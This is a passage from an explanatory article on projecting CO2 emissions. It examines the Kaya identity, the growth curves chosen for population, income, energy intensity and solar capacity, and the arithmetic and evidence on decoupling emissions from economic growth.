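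A falling total can start to rise even if each country's emissions keep changing at a constant rate. India emits about 3.4 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2026, 4.4% more than the year before. The other 34.8 billion tonnes are falling by about 0.9% a year, judging by the country figures from the Global Carbon Project. If the world total kept falling at its present 0.4% a year, it would reach 31 billion tonnes in 2076. If India and the rest of the world each kept their own rate, the total would fall until about 2041, then rise to 51 billion tonnes in 2076, when it would be growing by 2% a year. India alone would then emit 29 billion tonnes, more than twice what China emits now, which is a good reason to doubt that India's rate can last.

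A population example in *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity*, a chapter of course notes, starts in 1970 with 200 million people in the United States, growing by 0.75% a year, and 50 million in Mexico, growing by 3.5%. Projecting each country separately gives a total of 579 million in 2020, while treating them as one block growing by 1.3% gives 479 million. The 2020 censuses counted about 457 million. The cruder single-block projection came closer because Mexico's growth rate fell sharply. The separate projection for Mexico was 288 million, when the country had 126 million people, and the one for the United States was 40 million too low.

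Splitting emissions by sector has the same effect. Kemp-Benedict (2011), in *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks*, divided US emissions into those from operating capital (such as power stations and factories), from consumption (such as driving and heating homes) and from investment. With rates fitted to the decades up to 2005, emissions from capital tend towards growth of 2.2% a year, while those from consumption grow by 0.3%. The total therefore grows faster as capital's share rises, reaching just under 10 billion tonnes in 2050. Actual US emissions have fallen since 2005.

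The IPCC's 2000 report says that analyzing emissions only at the global level is often misleading, because emissions per person in the richest countries approach several hundred times those in the poorest. The models behind its scenarios divided the world into 9 to 15 regions. A regional projection makes sense if the analyst also lets the fastest growth rates fall and has a reason for how quickly they fall.

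### Objections to the identity

Because the Kaya identity is true by definition, no data can contradict it, and it explains nothing by itself. An analyst could replace GDP with the number of bicycles in the world, using bicycles per person and energy per bicycle, and still get exactly the right emissions. GDP is a better choice because other evidence shows that economic activity uses energy. When the IPCC organized its 2000 scenarios around the identity, it added that this implied no causal relationships among the drivers or between them and emissions.

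The identity is still useful as accounting. An analyst who uses it has to state four assumptions instead of combining them into one growth rate, and can then see which of them a surprising projection depends on. But the identity does not show what would happen to emissions if one term changed, because the others may change with it.

According to the IPCC's 2000 report, the terms are neither "fundamental driving forces in themselves" nor "generally independent from each other." Income affects how many children people have, and the number of workers affects income. Better technology raises income and can reduce the energy needed per unit of output. A 2014 blog post by an IPCC chapter author, *the global kaya identity*, gives the example of a 1% rise in income per person, which may raise emissions by less than 1% because the higher income lowers energy intensity.

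This kind of dependence can change a projection a great deal. *Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017) assumes that without climate policy, each 1% of economic growth raises emissions by 0.75%. If the economy grows by 4% a year, emissions grow by 3% and emissions intensity (CO2 per unit of GDP, the product of energy intensity and carbon intensity) falls by 1%. If the economy grows by 1.2%, emissions grow by 0.9% and emissions intensity falls by only 0.3%.

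Suppose an analyst has data from a period of 4% economic growth, expects growth to slow to 1.2%, and treats the terms as independent. The analyst keeps the 1% fall in emissions intensity, and so projects that emissions will grow by 0.2% a year. At that rate, emissions rise from 38.4 billion tonnes to 42 billion after fifty years. Allowing for the dependence gives 60 billion. If the dependence is real, treating the terms as independent exaggerates the effect on emissions of both slower and faster economic growth, so high-growth and low-growth scenarios end up too far apart.

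The 0.75 is an assumption for business as usual, and the paper cautions that the response of energy demand to income differs between countries. In 2025, world emissions grew by only about 0.16% for each 1% of economic growth. The Global Carbon Project also now finds countries on every continent where emissions are falling while the economy grows, which a fixed positive ratio would rule out. The example is therefore better evidence that dependence matters than of how large it is.

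Researchers disagree about its direction. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020) suggests that past improvements in efficiency have driven today's growth in emissions, population and living standards. If so, lowering energy intensity would eventually raise other terms in the identity and cancel some of the benefit. The table for 2025 does not clearly support this, since energy intensity fell twice as fast as its long-run average while income per person grew only slightly faster than its own. But the paper argues that growth responds to innovations accumulated over a long time, so one year is a weak test.

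Dependence between the terms can also hide errors. GDP is in the numerator of income per person and the denominator of energy intensity, so a projection that overestimates GDP but gets energy use right will overestimate income and underestimate energy intensity by the same percentage. Burgess and colleagues suspect something like this in the scenarios they examined for Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and Africa, where the errors were similar in size but opposite in direction. An analyst may miss both errors by checking only total emissions, or count a single mistake twice by checking each term separately.

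The IPCC concluded in 2000 that researchers knew too little about the links between the drivers to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2019) later attached probabilities using a model in which population and economic output affect each other. The model leaves out energy. Srikrishnan and colleagues argue that including it would add no information, because statisticians calculate CO2 emissions from energy use instead of measuring them directly. For the same reason, carbon intensity largely reflects the mix of fuels and cannot independently confirm the energy data.

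Kemp-Benedict's main objection is that the identity leaves out existing equipment. Suppose a country wants to cut its emissions by 80% between 2010 and 2050 and reduces its emissions intensity to a tenth of its 2010 level. According to the identity, its economy can then double by 2050, growing 1.7% a year. But power stations and factories keep roughly the emissions intensity they had when they were built, and in Kemp-Benedict's fit to US data only 3.7% of them retire each year. Average intensity therefore falls much more slowly than the intensity of new equipment.

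For the United States, Kemp-Benedict assumed economic growth of 3.1% a year and a tenfold cut by 2050 in the emissions intensity of new equipment and consumption. Under these assumptions, emissions in 2050 are 71% of their 1990 level. A simple use of the identity would apply the tenfold cut to the whole economy and give a little under 40%. With a tenfold cut by 2030 and another by 2050, Kemp-Benedict's model gives 30%. Also retiring 10% of equipment each year lowers emissions to 14% of their 1990 level, but raises the share of output that the country has to save and invest from 14% to 27%.

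## Choosing a curve for each driver

The four drivers in the Kaya identity can follow different kinds of curves. The evidence on which curve fits is strongest for population and most disputed for income and clean technology.

### Population

Until about 1960, the percentage growth rate of world population was itself rising, which is hyperbolic growth. The rate peaked in 1963 at more than 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina (2026) shows in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. But the number of people added each year has gone up and down without a lasting trend for more than sixty years, while the population more than doubled. In 1963 the world had 3.2 billion people and added about 73 million. The yearly addition reached 93.7 million in 1990 and is 68.9 million in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population*.

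An analyst in 1963 would therefore have projected population well with a straight line. Adding 73 million people a year gives 7.8 billion in 2026, and the actual figure is about 8.3 billion. Growth at the 1963 rate of 2.28% a year gives 13.2 billion. That rate was unusually high because China was recovering from a famine, but even 2% a year gives 11.1 billion.

A straight line probably won't fit population for the rest of the century. The United Nations (2024) expects population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. If the world kept adding 69 million people a year, it would have 12.3 billion in 2084, and if it kept growing at the present 0.83% a year, it would have 13.4 billion. A logistic curve comes closer to the UN's path, but it never falls, so it can't reproduce the decline after the peak. The UN's demographers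 project births, deaths and migration for each country by age group and add up the countries, rather than fitting a curve to the total. A quarter of the world's people already live in countries whose population has peaked, so a single growth rate for the world would describe few of them.

These projections also change. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that population will peak this century, compared with around 30% a decade earlier. Over the same decade, the UN's projection for 2100 fell by 700 million people, or 6%. If the other three drivers stay the same, a 6% smaller population means 6% lower emissions, which is a modest error compared with those in the other drivers.

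### Income per person

Most long-range projections assume that income per person grows by a constant percentage. Growth theory offers little independent support for this, because its models mostly build in the same assumption. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, which is still the standard starting point, long-run growth in income per person equals the rate of technological progress, and that rate is constant because the economist using the model assumes it is.

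Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2018), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, tested the assumption of exponential growth on 18 rich economies with data for 1960–2013. Growth was closer to linear in eleven. Five grew exponentially but more slowly than the 2–3% a year that policy institutions regard as normal, and only two grew exponentially at a faster rate.

The test in the preprint by Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) checks whether the yearly gains in income grow or stay the same size. For each country, the researchers tried 50 growth rates for the gains, from 0 to 6%, and fitted a statistical model that allows for one year's shock carrying over into the next. They then chose the rate with the best balance between fit and complexity. That rate was exactly zero for eleven countries, including the United States and France. For Sweden it was 0.25%, which is nearly linear.

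The result depends heavily on the financial crisis of 2008. When Lange and colleagues ended the data in 2007, only four countries still came out as linear, and in seven the gains grew by more than 2% a year. The estimate for the United Kingdom rose from 0.25% to 3.2%. A deep recession at the end of a record lowers the last gains, so a model fitted to the whole record shows no growth in them. But the crisis can't be the whole explanation, because a 2006 study by Wibe and Carlen, which used data only up to 2005, also found linear growth in most of its 28 countries and country groups, though with simpler statistics. Lange and colleagues report no clear evidence for either curve in rich countries in general.

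Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic output that hours worked and the stock of capital don't account for, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues more ambitiously that TFP grows by constant amounts, and that the amount has changed only a few times, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. NYU Stern, where Philippon teaches, reported at the time that the additive model beat the exponential one in every country with data.

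Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, make a slightly weaker claim with better tests. They first fitted both curves to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential ended up far too high. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5% growth at first but only about 1% after sixty years, when TFP had reached 2.5. Economists have spent decades trying to explain this slowdown in productivity growth, but it needs no separate explanation if growth is additive.

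Jones and colleagues tested the two models formally by updating each model's trend every year and forecasting ten years ahead, starting with a 90% prior probability on the exponential model. The American data were inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to 1. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60% larger than the additive model's. The additive model did better in most countries. Ireland was an exception, perhaps because its GDP figures are distorted, and China was ambiguous because its growth changed abruptly around 1980.

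Constant gains in TFP do not make income linear. As technology improves, firms invest in more capital, which raises output further. In the standard model, if capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. Suppose income per person starts out growing by 2% a year, of which TFP contributes 1.33%. After 74 years, which is the time from now to 2100, the three assumptions give the following results:

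| Assumption | Calculation | Income in 2100 (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Income grows exponentially | 1.02^74 | 4.3 |
| TFP grows linearly | (1 + 0.0133 × 74)^1.5 | 2.8 |
| Income grows linearly | 1 + 0.02 × 74 | 2.5 |

Philippon's result is therefore compatible with yearly income gains that keep getting larger, even though the percentage growth rate tends to zero.

The most damaging reply to the 2022 paper is a blog post, *Report likelihood ratios*, which calculates how much more probable the observed data are under one model than under the other. For American TFP since 1954, the data are about 50 times as probable under the linear model. But the yearly ups and downs in productivity growth have also become smaller since 1954. A linear model predicts this automatically, because shocks of constant size are a shrinking percentage of a growing total, while a simple exponential model assumes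 that the percentage shocks stay the same. When the post allows the shocks to shrink in both models, the ratio falls from 50 to 1.56, so nearly all of the linear model's advantage had come from predicting the size of the shocks. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally likely would then give the linear model a 61% chance.

The post also looks at British data going back to the 1200s. When both models can change their trend at the dates Philippon chose, the data favor the exponential by a factor of 3,742. The author warns against taking this number seriously, because a mistake in the code is more likely than evidence that strong. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, from The Roots of Progress, uses less arithmetic and reaches a similar view, that a line describes recent decades well but no single line fits longer periods.

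Jones and colleagues answer part of this in the 2026 paper by comparing the two models' forecast errors as well as their probabilities. The errors don't depend on assumptions about the noise in the same way, and the additive model still does better on American data. The objection from history is harder to answer, because a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential over a long enough period. Whether to extend the latest line to 2100 depends on whether another break will come before then, and three breaks in four centuries are too few to predict that.

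*Real GDP per capita* (2021) also models income in developed countries as growing by a constant amount each year, but limits the claim to those countries. World income per person grew by 2.2% in 2025, about the same as its average since the middle of the 19th century, so it shows no sign of linear growth. This is compatible with linear growth in rich countries because poorer countries have been growing faster and now make up a larger share of the total. An analyst can reasonably use constant yearly gains for rich countries and, for poorer ones, faster growth that slows as they catch up. Over 25 years the choice makes little difference.

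### Energy intensity

Energy intensity has been falling for a long time, and analysts usually extend the latest percentage rate. But "a fall of 2% a year" can mean at least three different things once the first year is over. Suppose that output grows by 2.5% a year and that energy intensity starts out falling by 2% a year. With continuous compounding, output after t years is e^(0.025t), and intensity might follow any of these curves:

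- It falls exponentially, by the same percentage every year: e^(−0.02t).
- Efficiency, meaning output per unit of energy, rises linearly. Intensity is one divided by efficiency: 1/(1 + 0.02t).
- Intensity itself falls linearly, by the same amount every year: 1 − 0.02t.

Energy use is output times intensity, with today's level set to 1.

| Year | Intensity falls exponentially | Efficiency rises linearly | Intensity falls linearly |
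|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 74 | 1.4 | 2.6 | none |

After ten years the three curves give results within about 4% of one another, and real records are too noisy to distinguish them. After 74 years, energy use is 1.4 times today's level on the first curve and 2.6 times on the second. On the third, it peaks in year 10 and falls to zero in year 50, when the economy is three and a half times its present size, and the formula gives negative energy use after that.

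The third curve, a straight line, is obviously wrong in the long run, but people still use it because it fits well over short periods. It can summarize twenty years of falling intensity, though it is a bad guide to the next fifty. *Debt, Growth, and the Carbon Lock-In* (2025) uses a linear fall for one of its illustrations and remarks that this seems to be what is observed in most cases.

The choice between the first two curves is harder. With linear efficiency gains, the yearly improvement in the example drops from 2% to 0.8% by year 74, while output keeps growing by 2.5%, so energy use accelerates. Part of the large result comes from pairing a linear curve for efficiency with an exponential one for output. If output also grows linearly, adding 2.5% of today's level every year, the results for year 74 are much lower:

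| | Intensity falls exponentially | Efficiency rises linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows exponentially | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Output grows linearly | 0.6 | 1.1 |

All four combinations start from the same two growth rates, and the highest projection is about four times the lowest. An analyst who believes technology improves by constant amounts should consider applying that belief to both drivers. Choosing a curve for each driver separately makes it easy to end up in the top right or bottom left corner without noticing.

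*Energy, economy, and emissions* (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Lykke, 2023) estimates both kinds of efficiency gain from 1971–2019 data using a state-space model, which treats quantities such as efficiency as hidden values that drift from year to year and infers them from noisy observations. In the model, world GDP equals total energy use times energy productivity (output per unit of energy). Productivity rises by an amount that can drift over time in the main version, and by a constant percentage in an alternative version.

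Output per tonne of oil equivalent has historically risen by about $103 a year (in 2005 dollars) in the linear version, or 1.7% a year in the exponential one. To project the future, Bennedsen and colleagues took energy use from published scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C and calculated the GDP that this energy could support. The exponential version gave more than twice as much GDP as the linear one. Projected emissions hardly differed, since both versions assume the same fuel use.

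An analyst can also fix GDP and calculate energy use, as in the Kaya identity. Linear gains would then mean more than twice as much energy for the same GDP. The published scenarios assume GDP paths that would need gains of $192 to $399 a year under the linear version, or two to four times the historical figure. Even exponential gains at the historical rate are enough for only one of the three scenarios from the main set. Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that the scenarios require a drastic break with past trends in efficiency.

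The study does not settle which curve is right. At the world level, the exponential version's errors in predicting GDP are correlated from one year to the next, which usually means that a model has missed something. The linear version's errors are not correlated, but it had an advantage because its yearly gain could change over time while the exponential rate was fixed. The long record favors the exponential version. World energy intensity fell by 2.1% in 2025, about twice its average rate since the mid-19th century. If efficiency had risen by the same amount each year, the percentage fall should have become smaller by now.

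The regional estimates differ too much to justify a single curve for the world. Energy productivity grew by about 2% a year in the rich countries and in most of Asia, but by only 0.2% in Latin America. In the Middle East and Africa it fell for two decades before 1990 and has risen by about 0.4% a year since.

### Carbon intensity and clean technology

Carbon intensity has changed the most slowly of the four drivers. In his 1995 paper *Technical Progress and Climatic Change*, the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel pointed out that the carbon in each unit of the world's energy had fallen by an average of 0.3% a year since about 1860. He called this decarbonization and attributed it to a shift from wood and coal to oil and then natural gas. Each fuel has more hydrogen per carbon atom than the one before (oil has about two hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom, and gas has four), so it releases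 less CO2 for the same heat. Ausubel thought the climate debate had underestimated this kind of technical change.

A decline of 0.3% a year halves carbon intensity in about 230 years and would lower it by 20% by 2100, too little to offset much growth in energy use. At this rate, the four combinations above give emissions in 2100 of between half and twice today's level, and nearly all of that range comes from output and efficiency. The decline has not been steady. Raupach and colleagues, whose 2007 paper reported the surge in emissions after 2000, found that the earlier fall in carbon intensity had stopped or reversed, mainly because of rapid growth in developing economies such as China. The fall had resumed by 2025.

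An exponential may be the wrong shape for carbon intensity, because carbon intensity depends on shares of the energy supply. Suppose a carbon-free source provides 2% of all energy and its share grows by 20% a year, while the carbon intensity of the rest stays the same. In the first year, overall carbon intensity falls by only 0.4%, close to Ausubel's long-run trend. Ten years later the share is 12%, and carbon intensity is falling by 2.8% a year. Extending the first year's rate would miss most of this change. The source's growth must also slow eventually, since at 20% a year its share would pass 100% in year 22. Researchers therefore often describe the spread of a new technology with a logistic curve.

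Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters missing the early part of such a curve. Through the 2000s and most of the 2010s, the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual solar installations staying roughly at their latest level. Actual installations kept growing, so each new edition started from a higher level and projected another nearly flat line. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the pattern famous by plotting the projections and the actual figures on one chart.

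The world installed about 17 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2010. In 2025 it installed 664 GW, according to the industry association SolarPower Europe, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Annual installations grew by an average of 28% a year between those dates. Someone who assumed in 2010 that the world would keep adding 17 GW a year would have expected a total of about 300 GW by the end of 2025, about a tenth of the actual total.

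The IEA has said that these scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a fair distinction, and governments did strengthen their policies. But the price of solar panels also fell much faster than the scenarios assumed. Edition after edition erred in the same direction, which is a good reason to change the curve.

The latest figures make it much less certain that solar power needs an exponential curve. Total solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, having tripled in four years, according to pv Europe. That is growth of 32% a year. But SolarPower Europe expects the world to install only 612 GW in 2026, 8% less than in 2025 and the first fall in more than twenty years. Its low scenario, reported by PV Tech, is a fall of 25%. The 612 GW forecast, which is the middle scenario, would still increase total capacity by about 20% in 2026, which is fast but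 well below the rate of the previous four years.

Forecasters disagree about what the fall means. China installed 382 GW in 2025, 57% of the world total, and SolarPower Europe expects installations there to fall 24% after policy changes. If that is right, installations elsewhere will grow by about 14%. They are growing on every other continent, and fastest in the Middle East and Africa, at 48%. SolarPower Europe therefore says the global decline is not a structural slowdown.

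The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) is more cautious. In December 2025 it wrote that the industry was "entering a low-growth phase", which Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) links partly to saturation in major markets. At the time BNEF expected yearly installations to fall by only 0.9%, from 655 to 649 GW. pv magazine notes that this is far smaller than the firm's 10% margin of error. By June 2026 the fall looked more likely. pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reports that BNEF's lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, expects growth to return afterwards, but much more slowly than before. S&P Global Energy, by contrast, expects that yearly installations peaked in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*.

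If solar capacity follows a logistic curve and yearly installations peaked in mid-2025, the ceiling would be unexpectedly low, at about 5,300 GW. Yearly additions on a logistic curve are largest when capacity is half the ceiling, and total capacity was about 2,670 GW in mid-2025. The table compares this curve with two others that start from 3,000 GW at the beginning of 2026.

| Assumption | Total capacity at the end of 2030 |
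|---|---|
| Exponential: capacity triples every four years | 11,800 GW |
| Linear: the world adds 664 GW every year | 6,300 GW |
| Logistic: additions peaked in mid-2025 | 5,000 GW |

S&P expects the world to add 2,800 GW of solar capacity between 2026 and 2030, which would bring the total to at least 5,800 GW. The total would be higher if the 2,800 GW, like S&P's figures for China, counts capacity at the grid connection, which is lower than the panels' rated capacity. Even 5,800 GW is above the logistic ceiling, so the forecasters who think installations have peaked are predicting several years of roughly level installations rather than a logistic curve. The IEA assumed the same in its scenarios for much of two decades and was wrong, although solar power was then a far smaller industry with more room to grow.

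A ceiling of 5,300 GW is hard to justify for other reasons too. Averaged over nights, clouds and seasons, solar panels produce about an eighth of their rated output, so that capacity would supply a little less than a fifth of the electricity the world uses now. Demand for electricity is growing, and some countries already get a larger share than that from solar. One year of lower installations, caused mostly by policy in one country, is weak evidence for a limit at that level. Exponential growth is also hard to justify, because tripling again by early 2030 would require installing more than 2,000 GW in 2029 alone, over three times the 2025 figure, and the most optimistic forecast for 2026 is a small decline.

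## Testing whether decoupling is fast enough

Emissions fall only if emissions intensity, the CO2 released per unit of GDP, falls faster than the economy grows. If GDP grows by g a year and intensity falls by d, emissions are multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − d) each year. They therefore fall only if d is greater than g/(1 + g), which is almost the same as g at ordinary growth rates. Decoupling is called absolute when intensity falls fast enough to reduce emissions, and relative when emissions still rise but more slowly than GDP.

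A target with a date needs a faster fall still. To bring emissions down to a fraction F of their present level in n years, intensity has to fall every year by

d = 1 − F^(1/n)/(1 + g)

The table gives this rate for targets in 2050, 24 years from now. "Near zero" here means a 95% cut, because a quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero.

| Economic growth per year | Flat emissions | Emissions halved | Near-zero emissions |
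|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

*Yearly fall in emissions intensity needed between 2026 and 2050, if both rates stay constant.*

The IEA's figures for 2025 imply that intensity fell by about 2.5%, half a percentage point too little to keep emissions flat. If the economy grows 3% a year, intensity would have to fall more than twice as fast to halve emissions by 2050, and nearly six times as fast to cut them by 95%.

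Slowing economic growth from 3% to 1% a year reduces the required annual fall in intensity by two thirds if the aim is flat emissions, but only from 14.3% to 12.6% if the aim is a 95% cut by 2050. For the 95% cut, the deadline matters more than growth. Moving it to 2100 lowers the required fall to 5.9% a year at 2% growth. These figures treat intensity as independent of growth, which may not be true, as with the Kaya identity.

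### Countries whose emissions are falling

Forty economies grew from 2016 to 2025 while their fossil CO2 emissions fell significantly, compared with 22 in the previous decade. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives these counts in *Global carbon budget* (2026), a web page summarizing the latest Global Carbon Budget. The count rises to 59 for 2019–2025, but not all of those trends are statistically significant, and six years is a short period that also includes a pandemic.

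The 40 economies emit 26% of the world's fossil CO2. China emits 32%, so it can't be one of them. The 40 have to cut their emissions by 2.8% to offset each 1% rise in the rest of the world's emissions. The number of decoupled countries can therefore nearly double while the world total hardly changes.

The Global Carbon Project's count uses territorial, or production-based, emissions, which are assigned to the country that releases them. Consumption-based accounts assign emissions to the country where people use the goods, so the emissions from making steel in China for a car sold in France count as French. A rich country can lower its territorial emissions by importing what its own factories used to make, but this doesn't lower its consumption-based emissions. The two accounts give the same total for the world.

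Absolute decoupling also appears in consumption-based accounts. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), from the British think tank Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), found it in 43 of 113 countries in 2015–2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. Another 40 countries had decoupled relatively. Green's summary of these results for the think tank, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, reaches that figure by adding both groups together, although emissions are still rising in the second.

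The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré, who long led the Global Carbon Budget, publicized the count of 59 countries in November 2026. The economist Timothée Parrique, a critic of green growth, replied two weeks later in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*. He checked the 35 countries for which a trade database has separate figures. In nine of them, consumption-based emissions rose between 2019 and 2024 while production-based emissions fell. The increases ranged from 1% in Switzerland to 24% in Luxembourg.

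That is a quarter of the countries checked, enough to show that the territorial count makes some of them look better than they are, but not enough to dismiss decoupling. Four of the nine increases were 5% or less, the 2024 data are provisional, and Parrique counted all greenhouse gases, whereas Le Quéré's figure covers only fossil CO2.

### The 2020 review and the rebound effect

The broadest survey of the evidence, a few years older, is *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* by Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020), which narrowed 11,609 references published between 1972 and June 2019 to 835 papers. It found that relative decoupling was common for both CO2 and materials, but long-term absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrialized countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for CO2, though this was less clear in consumption-based accounts.

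One of the reviewed studies shows that relative decoupling can be far too slow to stop material use from growing. Between 1900 and 2005, world GDP grew 22.8-fold and material use grew 8.4-fold. Material use per unit of GDP therefore fell by about 1% a year, a third of the rate needed to keep total material use flat.

Haberl and colleagues conclude that the decoupling rates observed so far can't produce large, rapid cuts in emissions, and that governments also need to reduce demand and enforce absolute limits. The evidence supports the first conclusion well for observed rates. But the review excluded all modelling of the future, and its literature ends in mid-2019, so it is weak evidence on how much faster decoupling could become.

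The review also suggests a limit to energy savings. Useful exergy measures the energy that does work, such as turning a wheel or heating a room, after losses in power stations and engines. The reviewed studies mostly found no decoupling between useful exergy and GDP. Primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, has grown more slowly than GDP largely because conversion has improved. That improvement must eventually end, because losses can't fall below zero. Carbon intensity can in principle fall all the way to zero, because energy can come entirely from carbon-free sources.

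Efficiency can also increase energy use. A more efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, so people drive more, and they spend the rest of the money they save on other things that take energy to produce. Economists call the lost part of the expected saving the rebound effect. If engineers expect to save 10 units of energy and the rebound is 30%, the real saving is 7. A projection that extends a measured trend in energy intensity already includes past rebound of this kind, because measured energy use includes it, but an analyst who adds up the expected savings from new equipment has to subtract it.

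Measured intensity does not show how much efficiency gains speed up economic growth. Haberl and colleagues include a study of the United Kingdom from 1971 to 2013 that attributes a quarter of GDP growth to better thermodynamic efficiency. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, a quarter of that growth comes from efficiency gains, and the same gains lower energy intensity by 2% a year. Energy use is then roughly flat. Without the gains, GDP and energy use would both grow by 1.5% a year. The gains therefore reduce annual growth in energy use by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the 2% fall in intensity.

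The one-quarter figure comes from one model of one country. Many other studies have tested statistically whether energy use drives GDP or the reverse, and their results vary with the region, period and method. Rebound is a good reason to discount promised savings, but the reviewed evidence doesn't reliably show by how much.

### How long deep cuts would take at present rates

The most pessimistic estimate in this debate comes from Vogel and Hickel (2023). In *Is green growth happening?*, they looked for absolute decoupling in 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, after the financial crisis and before the pandemic. A country qualified if its GDP rose every year and its consumption-based CO2 emissions showed a sustained fall, judged mainly by five-year averages. Eleven qualified, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a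 year, ranging from 0.8% to 4.0%. At these rates, the eleven countries would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95% from their 2022 levels, ranging from 73 to 369 years.

If emissions fall by a fraction m each year, a 95% cut takes ln 20/−ln(1 − m) years. The range is right, since a rate of 4.0% gives 73 years and 0.8% gives about 370. But a country cutting emissions at the average rate of 1.6% would need 186 years, not 223. Averaging the countries' times gives slow countries more weight than averaging their rates does. For example, the fastest and slowest countries alone have an average time of 221 years, but their average rate of 2.4% gives 123 years.

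Even that number depends almost entirely on assuming that the percentage stays constant. The next table compares the constant-percentage path with two others that begin with the same 1.6% fall.

| Assumption | Years to halve emissions | Years to cut them by 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall by 1.6% every year | 43 | 186 |
| The rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every year | 24 | 63 |
| Emissions fall by the same tonnage every year | 31 | 59 |

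The 223-year figure is therefore a projection. It shows that the 2013–2019 pace was far too slow to leave unchanged, but it isn't evidence that the pace will continue. Vogel and Hickel write that decoupling "can certainly be accelerated."

Assuming a constant rate of decline can also be too optimistic. The European Union's energy-related emissions fell by 2.2% in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy sector carbon emissions reached a new record in 2024*. Coal emissions fell by 11%, oil emissions fell by only 0.3%, and gas emissions stayed flat, so coal must have made up about a fifth of the total. If coal emissions kept falling by 11% a year and the rest didn't change, the total would be only 18% lower after twenty years, because there would be little coal left to cut. If the total fell by 2.2% every year, it would be 36% lower after the same period.

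The decline may not have lasted in all eleven countries. Australia, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg are also among the nine whose greenhouse gas footprints rose after 2019 in Parrique's data.

But Vogel and Hickel's main argument doesn't depend on the 223-year figure. They start from the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit with a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, and divide it among countries in proportion to population. At the 2013–2019 rates, the eleven countries would emit an average of 27 times their shares before completing the 95% cut, and even the best of them would emit five times its share. Assuming that emissions fall by a constant tonnage each year, rather than a constant percentage, roughly halves these totals, but they are still about 14 times the countries' shares on average and two and a half times in the best case.

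To stay within their shares, the countries would have had to cut emissions by 30% a year by 2025 and 38% a year by 2030. The United Kingdom, which came closest, was cutting by 3.1% a year and needed to reach 16% by 2025. These requirements depend on the temperature target and how the budget is divided. For 1.7°C, intensity would have to be falling nearly four times as fast by 2025 as it did in 2013–2019, instead of ten times as fast. Dividing the budget in proportion to population is a moral choice, and Vogel and Hickel consider it a minimum because it ignores past emissions. Dividing it in proportion to current emissions would let rich countries cut more slowly and force poor countries to cut faster.

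They also argue that countries can't speed up at will. Cutting emissions in a growing economy mostly means replacing power stations, vehicles and other equipment, and a country has only so many factories, skilled workers and materials. Growth adds to the energy demand that the new equipment has to meet, and every slow year leaves less of the carbon budget for later. This is a better reason for pessimism than the extrapolation, because it explains why the rate can't suddenly rise.

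The argument is strongest against the tenfold acceleration that the 1.5°C shares require, and much weaker against more modest targets. The United Kingdom's emissions intensity was already falling by 5.3% a year in 2013–2019. If that continued, the country could halve its emissions by 2050 with 2% annual economic growth.

Vogel and Hickel recommend that rich countries stop pursuing growth and scale down less necessary, carbon-intensive production, such as private jets and fast fashion. They warn against modelling this by lowering GDP and leaving the fall in carbon intensity unchanged. Closing an airline and closing a school could reduce GDP by the same amount but affect emissions very differently.

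### The environmental Kuznets curve

A rival view, the environmental Kuznets curve, holds that economic growth itself eventually reduces pollution, which rises with income per person up to a turning point and then falls. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality in 1955. An analyst who uses it in a projection doesn't need a separate assumption about how fast emissions intensity will fall, because the rate follows from income.

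Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger published the first such study in 1991, as part of an assessment of the North American Free Trade Agreement. They related air pollution in cities around the world to national income (Stern 2003, *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*). Sulphur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at an income of about $4,000–5,000 per person, while suspended particles seemed to decline even at low incomes. A background study for the World Bank's 1992 development report found similar turning points for local air pollution, but carbon emissions per person kept rising with income.

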